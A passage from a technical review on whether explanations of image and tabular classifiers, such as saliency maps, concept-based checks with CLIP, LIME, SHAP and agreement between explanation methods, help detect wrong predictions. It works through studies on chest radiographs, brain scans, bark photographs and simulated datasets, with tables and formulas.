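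They acknowledge the similarity but say that output codes lack an explanation check with a built-in option to reject. This distinction is weak because a program could easily reject predictions whose digits are far from every string. Dietterich and Bakiri also found that their codes can provide reliable class probabilities, so a user could instead reject predictions with low probabilities.

The check has some use despite its redundancy. Two layers trained for different tasks can give conflicting results for a borderline picture, and the accuracy figures show that these conflicts are informative. But confidence also tends to be low near the border between classes, which would explain why the two methods perform so similarly. If the activations are misleading, both layers will probably be wrong in the same way. For example, if the first layer classifies a husky in snow as a wolf, the second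 may well assign it the concepts of a wolf.

The objection also limits what we can conclude from the study about explanations. Nanda and colleagues present their method as a replacement for checks with LIME, TCAV and saliency maps, but they didn't test any of the three. They found that predictions are more accurate when two readings of the network agree, which doesn't show that a prediction is more likely to be right when its saliency map highlights the animal. A hospital study from 2026 tests saliency maps and LIME directly.

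Nanda and colleagues compare giving up readable concepts for automation to writing proofs that a computer can check but people may find hard to read. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a checked proof guarantees its conclusion if its assumptions are true, while two layers of a network can agree on a wrong label. They themselves say that the method has no performance guarantees.

They suggest giving each class several sets of concepts, to reflect differences between pictures of the same class. This could make the concepts less redundant, as long as the sets aren't just another function of the label.

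### Later checks with concepts described in words

No one seems to have replicated the study. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey, describes it in one sentence as a way to assess explanations, although the study uses explanations to assess predictions. Later teams have developed similar checks with CLIP, a model that compares pictures with phrases. These checks use readable concepts. The redundancy objection is also weaker against them, because their concept scores don't come from a layer trained on the class labels.

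*Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (Nguyen, Li and Peng, 2025) describes a method called ORCA. Each class gets a list of $K$ concepts, such as "humps on back" for a camel. CLIP ranks the concepts of all the classes by how well they match the picture. Confidence is high if the top $K$ concepts all belong to one class and low if they belong to several. A refined version, ORCA-R, gives more weight to higher ranks. With $K = 3$, the weights are 0.44, 0.35 and 0.22. If the top three concepts belong to camel, horse and camel, in that order, the prediction is "camel" with a confidence of about 0.65.

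The lists still took some manual work. For the two datasets with ten classes, a language model proposed concepts and the researchers picked the ten most distinctive for each class. For larger datasets, they selected concepts automatically from an existing collection.

They compared the method with the model's confidence on five datasets, two of which contain satellite images. The table shows failure-detection AUROCs for one of the two versions of CLIP they tested. The middle column is for a method that uses the same kind of concepts but simply averages their scores for each class.

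| Dataset | Confidence from class names | Confidence from averaged concepts | ORCA-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.889 | 0.893 | 0.890 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.812 | 0.825 | 0.834 |
| ImageNet | 0.794 | 0.808 | 0.809 |
| EuroSAT (satellite) | 0.764 | 0.739 | 0.776 |
| RESISC45 (satellite) | 0.779 | 0.775 | 0.782 |

On CIFAR-10, the concepts add almost nothing to the AUROC, but they help catch confident errors. At a threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions, ORCA-R accepts 53% of wrong ones, compared with 59% for ordinary confidence. The largest gains are on satellite images with the other version of CLIP, where AUROC rises from 0.617 to 0.690 on EuroSAT and from 0.681 to 0.743 on RESISC45. Nguyen and colleagues point out that such images are unlike CLIP's training data, so concepts may be more useful under distribution shift.

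However, the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the check, because ORCA also changes the predictions. On EuroSAT, the version in the table raises accuracy from 41% to 50%, so each AUROC is computed on a different set of right and wrong answers. A cleaner test would keep the original predictions and measure whether the concept scores reveal errors that confidence misses.

In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) keep the predictions of an existing network, which sorts photographs into ten classes with 96.7% accuracy. Their check uses 18 concepts chosen by people, such as wheels and ears.

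1. A linear map translates the network's activations into CLIP's representation.
2. The program compares every pair of concepts and records which matches the picture better, for example whether "metallic" beats "ears".
3. It compares the resulting pattern with typical patterns for right and wrong predictions of the same class.
4. It flags the prediction if the pattern is closer to the one for wrong predictions.

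Overall, the check caught 16.3% of the errors and left 95.1% of the correct predictions unflagged, which corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.56. In the results for single classes, it caught at least half of the errors in each class. These figures can't all describe the same test, because the overall rate can't be lower than the rate in every class. The test also included only about 40 errors, or around four per class, and Hu and colleagues don't compare the check with the model's confidence.

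Hu and colleagues' figures suggest that comparing the network's labels with CLIP's would be a much stronger check. CLIP alone classified 98.8% of the 5,000 test pictures correctly, including 145 of the 163 that the network got wrong. Flagging every picture on which the two models' labels differ would therefore catch at least 145 errors, or 89%, with only about 40 false alarms, and would need no concepts. They considered this but rejected it because CLIP takes too much computation to run alongside the network, whereas their own check adds only a single linear layer.

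## Explanations that point where an expert would look

In a 2026 preprint, Chapagai and colleagues tested whether chest radiograph classifiers are more often right when their explanations concentrate on the chest. They used radiographs from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States to train DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and can relate any patch to any other. They tested both networks on other NIH patients and on patients from Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi.

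The test covered up to 12 findings per radiograph, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, with a separate yes-or-no decision for each. Each network made 303,768 of these decisions. Roughly half to two-thirds of the "yes" decisions, which Chapagai and colleagues call flags, were wrong, so there were many errors for a check to find.

| Hospital | Radiographs | Wrong flags, DenseNet-121 | Wrong flags, ViT-B/16 |
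|---|---|---|---|
| NIH (training hospital) | 21,834 | 64% of 19,862 | 66% of 20,214 |
| Stanford | 720 | 47% of 480 | 49% of 679 |
| Hanoi | 3,000 | 57% of 1,160 | 63% of 1,502 |

### Scoring a map without an expert

The confidence score in this study is the decision margin, which is the distance between the network's output $p$ and the decision threshold $t$ on a logarithmic scale:

$$m = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

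With a threshold of 0.2, an output of 0.25 gives a margin of 0.29 and an output of 0.5 gives 1.39. A "no" has a negative margin, and the size of the margin measures how confident the "no" is.

The plausibility score is anatomical enrichment:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the map's importance inside the chest}}{\text{share of the picture that the chest covers}}$$

If the chest covers half the picture and contains 80% of the importance, enrichment is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. A map that spreads importance evenly scores 1 however large the chest is. Dividing by the chest's share of the picture matters because hospitals frame the chest differently, so the share of importance inside it could change even if the network behaved the same way.

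A segmentation network outlines the lungs and heart, and a program joins the outlines into one region and widens it slightly, so nobody has to mark the chest. On average, this region contained 96% to 99% of the area that radiologists had marked as abnormal.

A map that highlights the wrong lung scores as well as one that highlights the correct one. Fewer than 3% of DenseNet-121's flags had an enrichment below 1, so the network almost never made the equivalent of the wolf classifier's mistake. The study therefore mainly tests whether flags are more reliable when their maps concentrate more on the chest. A stricter program could check whether the map highlights a particular part of the chest for each finding, such as the heart for an enlarged heart, but Chapagai and colleagues didn't test one.

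They computed Grad-CAM maps for every decision. They computed LIME explanations and SHAP values for at most 500 radiographs per site because of the computation required.

Before the analysis, they wrote down three hypotheses:

1. Maps for the same finding concentrate less on the chest at a new hospital.
2. Maps for wrong flags concentrate less on the chest than maps for correct flags. This is premise 3.
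3. Adding enrichment to confidence improves failure detection at a new hospital. This is premise 4.

The first was true only for DenseNet-121, whose enrichment fell for five of the six findings they could compare at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and rose for none. For ViT-B/16, enrichment fell for some findings and rose for others. A monitoring program could use such shifts to detect that the data have changed, but they don't show that predictions have become less reliable. Conversely, according to Chapagai and colleagues, Mamun and colleagues (2026) found that the network's calibration got worse at a new hospital while the share of importance inside the lungs stayed largely stable.

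### Plausible maps and wrong flags

The failure-detection AUROCs for flags give little support to premise 3.

| Network | Hospital | Decision margin | Grad-CAM enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 |
| | Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 |
| | Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 |
| ViT-B/16 | NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 |
| | Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 |
| | Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 |

The margin predicts errors only modestly well, but better than enrichment does in all six rows. Enrichment was clearly informative only for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi.

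LIME and SHAP gave similar results. For DenseNet-121, LIME's enrichment had an AUROC of 0.496 at the NIH and 0.600 in Hanoi, and SHAP's had 0.454 and 0.556. At Stanford, LIME's was 0.411, so wrong flags there tended to have the more plausible explanations. For ViT-B/16, both methods stayed between 0.470 and 0.544 at every site. This agreement matters most for ViT-B/16 because Grad-CAM works poorly on it. Its Grad-CAM maps were nearly uniform, and their enrichment correlated little with LIME's or SHAP's.

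The maps did at least depend on what the networks had learned. When Chapagai and colleagues randomised each network's final layer, the new maps had almost no correlation with the originals for DenseNet-121 and a slightly negative correlation for ViT-B/16.

### Why the relation changed between hospitals

For DenseNet-121, more plausible maps were associated with slightly worse flags at the NIH and better flags in Hanoi. Chapagai and colleagues call this a reversal, but the NIH result is weak support for that. Its 95% interval runs from 0.468 to 0.502 around an estimate of 0.484, so that result alone is compatible with no relation. But the difference between the two hospitals is clear.

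Much of it probably comes from the mix of findings. In this invented example, the network flags an enlarged heart 100 times and infiltration (a hazy patch in the lung) 100 times. All maps for the same finding have the same enrichment.

| Finding | Enrichment | Correct flags, hospital A | Correct flags, hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 1.9 | 40 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Infiltration | 1.4 | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 |

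Enrichment is the same for every flag of a given finding, so it can't separate right flags from wrong ones within that finding. Pooling the findings gives enrichment an AUROC of 0.40 at hospital A and 0.70 at hospital B, but only because enrichment differs between the findings and flags for one are more reliable than flags for the other.

The real data show the same pattern. In Hanoi, DenseNet-121 flagged infiltration 195 times, but only 58 radiographs showed it, so at least 137 of those flags were wrong. The infiltration maps had a median enrichment of 1.33, compared with 1.59 for all flags. These flags alone would make low enrichment look like a sign of error.

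Chapagai and colleagues also measured failure detection separately for each finding at each hospital, wherever there were at least 20 right and 20 wrong flags. For DenseNet-121, enrichment beat chance in 3 of 20 such groups, and the margin did so in 14. For ViT-B/16, enrichment beat chance in none of 23 groups, and the margin did so in 18. With DenseNet-121, enrichment had a median AUROC within a finding of 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi.

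Label quality may also contribute. The NIH labels were extracted from written radiology reports and contain many mistakes, while five radiologists agreed on each Hanoi label. Some "wrong" NIH flags are probably real findings that the labels missed, and their maps would look like those of correct flags. This would make enrichment look less informative at the NIH than it is. But the same mistakes should also make the margin look less informative, and it still reached 0.646 there.

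### Adding plausibility to confidence

A weak signal can still be useful if it catches errors that confidence misses. To test whether enrichment does this, Chapagai and colleagues combined the margin with a second confidence signal, the agreement between the network's outputs for a radiograph and for its mirror image. They fitted this combination with and without enrichment on half of the NIH test patients, then compared the two versions on the remaining patients and at the other hospitals.

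Adding enrichment changed the AUROC for flags by between −0.023 and +0.005. The confidence intervals exclude a gain above 0.011 for either network at any site. A gain of 0.011 would correctly order about 11 more of every 1,000 pairs of one correct and one wrong flag. According to Chapagai and colleagues, Ademola and Bodhani (2026) also combined explanation quality with confidence to decide which radiographs a model should defer to a person. They used a single dataset, with no change of hospital, and reported only marginal gains.

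The largest change was a loss for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi. At the NIH, the fitted weight on enrichment was −0.071, so raising enrichment by one standard deviation lowered the estimated odds of a correct flag by about 7%. When Chapagai and colleagues refitted the combination on the Hanoi data, the weight was +0.348, which raises the odds by about 42%. The NIH combination therefore penalised high-enrichment maps in Hanoi when it should have favoured them.

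Refitting corrected the sign but didn't reliably improve the AUROC, which rose by 0.009 (confidence interval −0.008 to 0.024). It didn't make enrichment useful for finding wrong flags in any of the six combinations of network and hospital.

Signals other than explanations can also go wrong at a new hospital. In Hanoi, the margin alone had an AUROC of 0.685 for DenseNet-121. Combining it with the mirror-image signal lowered this to 0.669, and adding enrichment lowered it further to 0.646.

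A reviewer with time for only half of DenseNet-121's 1,160 flags in Hanoi would see the difference clearly.

| Which 580 flags to keep | Wrong flags among them |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | About 328 |
| Highest enrichment | About 292 |
| Largest margin | About 244 |

At the NIH, 64.8% of the flags in the half with the highest enrichment were wrong, slightly more than the 63.6% among all flags.

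These results concern one number computed from each map. Chapagai and colleagues didn't ask radiologists to read the maps, and a radiologist might notice something the number doesn't measure. However, the clinicians who saw heat maps from biased models gained little from them.

### Missed findings

The results are more encouraging when the network answers "no", where an error is a missed finding. For these answers, DenseNet-121's enrichment had AUROCs of 0.351 at the NIH, 0.300 at Stanford and 0.221 in Hanoi. These values are far enough below 0.5 that reversing the score would make it informative. In Hanoi, treating a *less* concentrated map as a sign of a correct "no" would give an AUROC of 0.779.

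This makes sense because the map shows evidence for the finding. If the finding is absent, the little evidence there is may come from anywhere in the picture. If the network narrowly misses a real finding, there is fairly strong evidence in the chest, but not enough to reach the threshold. But a near miss also has a small margin, and the margin did better than reversed enrichment at the NIH (0.830 against 0.649) and in Hanoi (0.842 against 0.779). The two were about equal at Stanford (0.697 and 0.700).

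With the weights fitted at the NIH, enrichment again added almost nothing. After refitting at each hospital, it did help:

| Network and hospital | Gain in AUROC for missed findings |
|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 0.030 |
| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 0.024 |
| ViT-B/16, Stanford | 0.052 |

These are the only clear gains from explanations in the study, and they come from an analysis that Chapagai and colleagues added after the planned one. Getting them also requires the manual work that automatic scoring had removed, because someone has to label radiographs at each new hospital. The refitting used 720 radiographs from Stanford and 3,000 from Hanoi, each labelled by several radiologists.

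Chapagai and colleagues think such labels are better used to adjust the decision thresholds and confidence scores, and their data support this. With the thresholds from the NIH, DenseNet-121 found only about 1 of 121 cases of fluid in the lungs (edema) at Stanford, although it was fairly good at ranking cases with edema above cases without it. A lower threshold would presumably catch many of the missed cases.

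### The map and the score contain the same evidence

For a network like DenseNet-121, there is an exact link between the map and the score. The last convolutional layer produces a grid of $Z$ positions, here 10 × 10, with an activation $A^k_{ij}$ for each channel $k$ at each position. The network averages each channel over the grid, multiplies the averages by weights $w_k^c$ and adds a constant $b_c$, called the bias:

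$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k w_k^c \left(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}\right)$$

The class activation map applies the same weights at each position without averaging first:

$$M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}$$

Adding up the map over all positions and changing the order of the two sums gives

$$\sum_{i,j} M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w_k^c \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = Z\,(S_c - b_c)$$

The sum of the map's values is therefore proportional to the class score minus its bias. Grad-CAM produces nearly the same map. Raising one activation by 1, at any position, raises its channel's average by $1/Z$ and the score by $w_k^c/Z$. So Grad-CAM's weights are $w_k^c/Z$, and its map is the class activation map divided by $Z$, with negative values set to zero.

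Someone who looks at the map to confirm the score is therefore looking at the same evidence twice. A number computed from the map could still add something to confidence, as an example with a grid of four cells shows. The chest covers two of the cells.

| | Map inside the chest | Map outside the chest | Total | Score minus bias | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture 1 | 6 and 2 | 0 and 0 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
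| Picture 2 | 0 and 2 | 6 and 0 | 8 | 2 | 0.5 |

The scores are identical even though the evidence is in different places, because the total reflects only how much evidence there is. For flags in the real data, the correlation between enrichment and margin stayed between −0.15 and 0.15, so enrichment did not duplicate the margin. It failed to improve failure detection because the location of the evidence had little to do with whether the flag was right.

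### The right place and the wrong label

A confident false positive, like a correct detection, is usually based on something in the chest. If a network mistakes a blood vessel for a nodule, the saliency map will highlight the vessel. The map looks plausible, even though the prediction is wrong, because the vessel is in the lung, where a nodule would be.

Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, compared the maps for such errors with a finer standard, the boxes radiologists had drawn around abnormalities. They computed 1,528 integrated-gradients maps for three networks on radiographs from the same Vietnamese collection Chapagai and colleagues used. When a network predicted the wrong finding, its map still concentrated on real abnormal regions more than expected by chance. A reader who checked only the location would have accepted these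 wrong labels.

The maps also overlapped little with the boxes when the predictions were correct. Zain and colleagues' overlap score, precision-mass, is presumably the share of importance inside the boxes, and it was no higher than 0.153 for any network. For one network, 51.4% of the missed findings were "attentive" misses, which seems to mean that the map highlighted the abnormality but the network didn't report it. The researchers conclude that overlap with the boxes shouldn't count as evidence of a correct diagnosis. Their analysis covers one dataset and leaves out three important findings, including collapsed lungs, but it agrees with the larger study.

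In *BarkNet-Lite*, Ali, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a network to identify 20 tree species from photographs of their bark. It misclassified 88 of 2,149 test pictures. For the misclassified pictures they examined, the Grad-CAM maps for the true species and the predicted species highlighted the same patch of bark. Most of the species pairs that the network confused have bark that looks similar.

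The network's probabilities were much more useful than the maps. Ali and colleagues report that confidence clearly separated right predictions from wrong ones. Over the 88 errors, the network gave an average probability of 0.55 to the wrong species it chose and 0.20 to the true one. The true species was its second choice in about three-quarters of the errors, so a user shown the top two candidates would usually see the right one even when the network's first choice was wrong. The maps were a weak test because the photographs were taken from 20 to 60 centimetres away, so almost any map would highlight the trunk. Ali and colleagues give no failure-detection AUROC for either the probabilities or the maps.

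### Correct answers with misplaced maps

The opposite problem occurs with brain scans, where the labels are right but the maps miss the tumour. Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI*, trained six networks to distinguish three kinds of tumour from healthy scans. The networks were 94.5% to 95.6% accurate on 1,600 test images.

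Experts had outlined the tumour in 165 of these images. The best combination of network and explanation method, ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny with Grad-CAM, put the peak of its map inside the outline 25.5% of the time. LIME did worse in a sample of 20 images, with no hits for four of the six networks. The task was hard partly because the average tumour covered only 1.6% of the image.

Rejecting every prediction whose map peaked outside the tumour would therefore have rejected about 123 of the 165. The outlined images come from a collection on which ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny made only about 4 mistakes in 305 images, so at least 119 of the 123 rejected predictions would have been correct.

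Rejecting predictions by confidence wasted much less effort. When Asare set aside the 10% of all test images on which this network was least confident, accuracy on the rest rose from 95.0% to 98.0%. About 51 of the 160 rejected predictions were wrong. The comparison somewhat favors confidence, because the full test set contains harder images with more errors to find.

The maps were no better for identifying which network to trust. Asare used 40 images to measure how much of each network's Grad-CAM importance fell inside the brain and how much fell in the outer border of the image. He then blanked out everything except the brain, and separately tested the networks on scans from another source.

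| Network | Importance inside the brain | Importance in the border | Accuracy lost without the background | Accuracy on scans from another source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-M | 98.8% | 0.5% | 1.1 points | 93.0% |
| Swin-V2-S | 96.6% | 0.8% | 1.3 points | 86.0% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny | 91.6% | 3.9% | 0.9 points | 93.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | 51.7% | 32.9% | 0.6 points | 95.0% |
| MedSigLIP-448 | 49.8% | 35.2% | 1.3 points | 77.6% |
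| DINOv2-L | 40.4% | 41.5% | 0.4 points | 92.7% |

ViT-L/16 was the most accurate model on the new scans, although its maps were among the least plausible. Swin-V2-S had nearly ideal maps but was the second-least accurate.

The maps of ViT-L/16 and DINOv2-L also seem unfaithful. They assign a third or more of their importance to the border, but removing the background barely affected either network's accuracy. A user who rejected the networks' predictions for relying on the border would be misled by the maps.

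On the new scans, MedSigLIP-448 became badly miscalibrated and made many errors with high confidence. Asare doesn't report how well the model's confidence still ranked right predictions above wrong ones.

### Where overlap did go with accuracy

Some studies find that the explanations of better models point closer to where an expert would look. *Is our attention misplaced?* (2026) compared a convolutional network with a vision transformer on chest radiographs and mammograms.

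| Images | Model | Accuracy | Agreement with radiologists' annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest radiographs | ResNet50 | 70.4% | 88.07% |
| | Vision transformer | 77.4% | 94.72% |
| Mammograms | ResNet50 | 90.26% | 94.85% |
| | Vision transformer | 95.53% | 96.96% |

On both datasets, the transformer was more accurate and its maps agreed more with the radiologists. But only two models were compared, and the brain-scan results show that such a pattern can easily disappear when more models are included. The comparison also doesn't show which of the transformer's predictions are wrong, because a model's maps could be better on average than another model's even if they were equally good for its right and wrong predictions.

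*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) found that, in individual cases, Grad-CAM located findings better when the model was more confident. This helps anyone who wants a map to show where a confident model found something. It is less helpful for detecting failures, because a signal that tracks confidence is likely to repeat what confidence already shows.

In Chapagai and colleagues' Stanford data, the peak of DenseNet-121's map fell inside the radiologists' outline for 68.7% of the findings the network correctly flagged, compared with 54.1% of all outlined findings, including those it missed. Its localisation was therefore better for findings it detected. ViT-B/16 showed the opposite pattern, with 15.1% for correctly flagged findings and 36.8% for all outlined findings, but these figures are hard to interpret because Grad-CAM performed poorly on that network.

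All of these comparisons leave out false positives in healthy patients. When there is no lesion, a radiologist has nothing to outline, so the overlap between the map and the outline is undefined. Anyone using overlap to check a flag would first have to find out whether the lesion exists, which is what the flag was supposed to indicate.

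## Agreement between explanation methods and between models

A program can explain one prediction with two methods, or apply one method to two models, and compare the explanations. This does not require an expert's outline or a list of acceptable evidence. If agreement distinguished right predictions from wrong ones, predictions could be checked with computing time and almost no human labour.

### Measuring agreement

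Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists what they count as a disagreement between two explanations. All but one said that the raw importances aren't comparable, because each method has its own scale. They look instead at which features come top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four of them use only the $k$ features with the largest absolute importance:

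- Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ that the two explanations have in common.
- Rank agreement also requires a shared feature to have the same rank in both.
- Sign agreement requires the same sign instead of the same rank.
- Signed rank agreement requires both.

The other two use every feature of interest. Rank correlation is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. With $n$ features and a difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of feature $i$, it is

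$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Pairwise rank agreement is the share of all pairs of features that both explanations put in the same order.

Suppose two methods explain the same "wolf" prediction:

| Region | Method A | Rank | Method B | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Snow | 0.4 | 2 | −0.4 | 2 |
| Ears | 0.3 | 3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Trees | 0.2 | 4 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Sky | 0.1 | 5 | 0.2 | 4 |

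With $k = 3$, the measures give very different answers:

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Both top threes are fur, snow and ears | 3/3 |
| Rank agreement | Only snow has the same rank | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Fur and ears have the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | No region matches on both | 0/3 |
| Rank correlation | 1 − (6 × 10)/(5 × 24) | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 6 of 10 pairs are in the same order | 0.6 |

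Feature agreement between A and B is perfect, but snow counts towards "wolf" in A and against it in B. A user who distrusts snow as evidence would probably reject the prediction after reading A, but might accept it after reading B.

Some studies use Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, which here is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A pairwise rank agreement of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a $\tau$ of zero, meaning no relation between the two rankings.

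Feature agreement can also be misleadingly high when there are few features. Two top-five lists drawn from the same seven features must share at least three, and two random lists share 71% of their features on average.

### How often methods disagree

Of the 25 data scientists, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Krishna and colleagues then measured disagreement among LIME, SHAP and four gradient methods.

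On COMPAS, a dataset that describes criminal defendants by seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. On news articles, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. On pictures, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored the same ready-made regions, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had one of 0.001 when they scored single pixels. Much of that difference probably comes from the size of the units, since a few regions are far easier to rank than thousands of pixels.

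Agreement also depends on the type of model. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) compared explanations of two text classifiers, an older recurrent network and a transformer. On sentences from film reviews, the average Kendall's $\tau$ was as follows.

| Pair of methods | Recurrent network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.97 | 0.50 |
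| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.81 | 0.04 |

Grad-SHAP is based on integrated gradients, so it is unsurprising that the two agree. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate SHAP's importances, but they barely agreed on the transformer. The low correlations between explainers on chest radiographs in 2026 suggest that newer work hasn't solved the problem of disagreement between methods.

Low rank correlations can exaggerate the disagreement a reader would notice, because they count every word, including the many unimportant ones whose order hardly matters. In one example from Neely and colleagues, the methods highlighted roughly the same words, but the average $\tau$ was only 0.01.

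### What practitioners do about it

Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 researchers and engineers (24, according to the paper's introduction) and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. When participants thought the explanations disagreed and chose one, they picked SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements involving it, and its fame seems to have helped.

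When explanation methods disagree, the choice of method can determine whether someone accepts a prediction. One of the data scientists described two explanations of the same loan denial, produced by different methods for the same applicant and model. A past bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in the other. The data scientist would have trusted the prediction with the first explanation but not with the second.

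The study can't show whether any of these choices helped people find errors, because Krishna and colleagues told participants to assume that the prediction was correct.

### Why faithful explanations can disagree

Two explanations can disagree even when both are exactly right. For example, a model might compute the score $3a + b$ for an input with $a = 1$ and $b = 5$.

| Explanation | Importance of $a$ | Importance of $b$ |
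|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline $a = 0$, $b = 0$ | 3 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline $a = 0$, $b = 4$ | 3 | 1 |

The gradient measures the effect of small changes, while integrated gradients measure the effect of the difference from the baseline, so moving the baseline reverses the order. For a linear model like this one, SHAP gives the same result as integrated gradients with the average input as the baseline. All three rows are correct, but they provide no evidence about whether the prediction is right.

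The difference between gradients and integrated gradients also shows up in real data. In Krishna and colleagues' tests on COMPAS, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients. Integrated gradients consistently agreed with gradient × input, which multiplies each derivative by the input's value. The methods in one pair consistently disagreed with those in the other.

Sampling noise also causes disagreement, as LIME's varying explanations of the same document showed. It can't explain most of Krishna and colleagues' results, because they ran the sampling methods with far more samples than usual or until adding more made little difference.

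### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Explanations also differ between models when the explanation method stays the same. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four models built from decision trees and one linear model, a logistic regression, on each of 24 datasets, then compared SHAP explanations for cases in which all five models made the same prediction. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, and the models' top three features differed by at least one in 76.8%.

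For defendants whom both models rated high-risk, the most important feature was prior convictions in XGBoost, a tree model, and age in the logistic regression. A user who considers age unacceptable evidence would accept XGBoost's prediction and reject the logistic regression's, though the predictions are identical.

Thackshanaramana attributes most of the disagreement to the type of model. Explanations from two tree models had an average correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.42 for a tree model and the linear one. A tree can represent an interaction, such as experience counting for more when a person is also educated, while a linear model has to spread that effect over separate features. Explanations varied about 20 times as much between models as between repeated runs of SHAP on the same model, so sampling noise accounts for little of the disagreement.

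The preprint is less convincing in its central experiment. It trained XGBoost twice with different random seeds, found a correlation of exactly 1.000, and concluded that retraining adds no variation. But XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so the two runs probably produced the same model.

Explanations did vary between neural networks. Pairs of networks had an average correlation of 0.55, and 34.4% of their comparisons fell below 0.5, nearly the rate for the whole study. A small test on handwritten digits gave a similar rate of 32.2%. Image classifiers are usually neural networks, so retraining one may change its explanation about as much as switching to another type of model.

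### What agreement predicts

Thackshanaramana turns agreement into a score for each case. With $k$ models and the rank correlation $\rho_{ij}$ between the explanations from models $i$ and $j$, the score is the average over all pairs:

$$R = \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\rho_{ij}$$

If three models have pairwise correlations of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, then $R$ is 0.6. To test the score, the study computed it from four models and checked whether the fifth model's explanation agreed. It agreed in 89.2% of cases with $R$ above 0.7 and 34.1% of cases with $R$ below 0.5. Thackshanaramana set these thresholds on the same datasets, so the gap may be smaller on other datasets.

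In the study, agreement among four explanations predicted agreement with a fifth. This is useful for someone who has to give a loan applicant a reason and doesn't want it to depend on the choice of model. But the result is about the stability of the explanation, and the study doesn't report whether high-scoring predictions were more often correct.

The study's design also removes many errors in advance, because it keeps only the 68.3% of cases on which all five models agreed. Every dataset in the study has two classes, so when the models disagree, at least one must be wrong. Comparing their predictions would flag all of these cases without using explanations. Cases with $R$ above 0.7 make up about the top quarter of the cases where the models agreed, so a check that accepted only these would cover roughly 17% of all predictions.

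In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) simulated 81 datasets, so they knew the true effect of each feature on the outcome. For each dataset, they took ten models with accuracies within three percentage points of each other and measured how similarly the models ranked the features. They then correlated this agreement with how well the explanations recovered the true effects.

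| Agreement among models | Correlation with recovering the order of importance | Correlation with recovering the direction of effects |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP explanations | 0.792 | 0.326 |
| LIME explanations | 0.695 | 0.217 |
| Predictions, compared with SHAP's recovery | 0.088 | 0.344 |
| Predictions, compared with LIME's recovery | 0.023 | 0.131 |

The correlations for the order of importance are strong, and they are the best evidence that agreement is a sign of anything beyond agreement itself. When equally accurate models rank features very differently, a researcher should not treat any one ranking as a fact about the data. In one dataset, the same feature ranked first in one model and eleventh of 20 in another.

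The correlations are much weaker for direction, which a user needs to know to tell whether snow counted for or against "wolf". With 81 datasets, LIME's correlation of 0.217 is barely distinguishable from zero. For the direction of SHAP's effects, Wang and colleagues' table shows that agreement between predictions is more informative than agreement between explanations, although they write that the reverse is consistently true.

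Their measure describes a whole dataset, so it can't separate the right predictions in it from the wrong ones. Recovering a true effect in the data is also different from being faithful to the model. If a model relies on the wrong feature, a faithful explanation of it will misrepresent the data.

### Agreement and shared errors

Most recently, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) claimed in *XALIGN* that agreement between explanations is a practical indicator of robustness, meaning that an explanation doesn't depend on one technique. Their software shows three sets of feature importances (LIME and two versions of SHAP) next to the decision rules from the same model.

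That is reasonable, but they judged agreement by eye rather than with a numerical measure. Two of their three methods also estimate the same SHAP values, so those two are hardly independent. In a dataset of German loan applicants, all three methods agreed about the feature "other installment plans", but the model's rules contradicted them. Someone who looked only at the three methods would have thought the explanation was robust.

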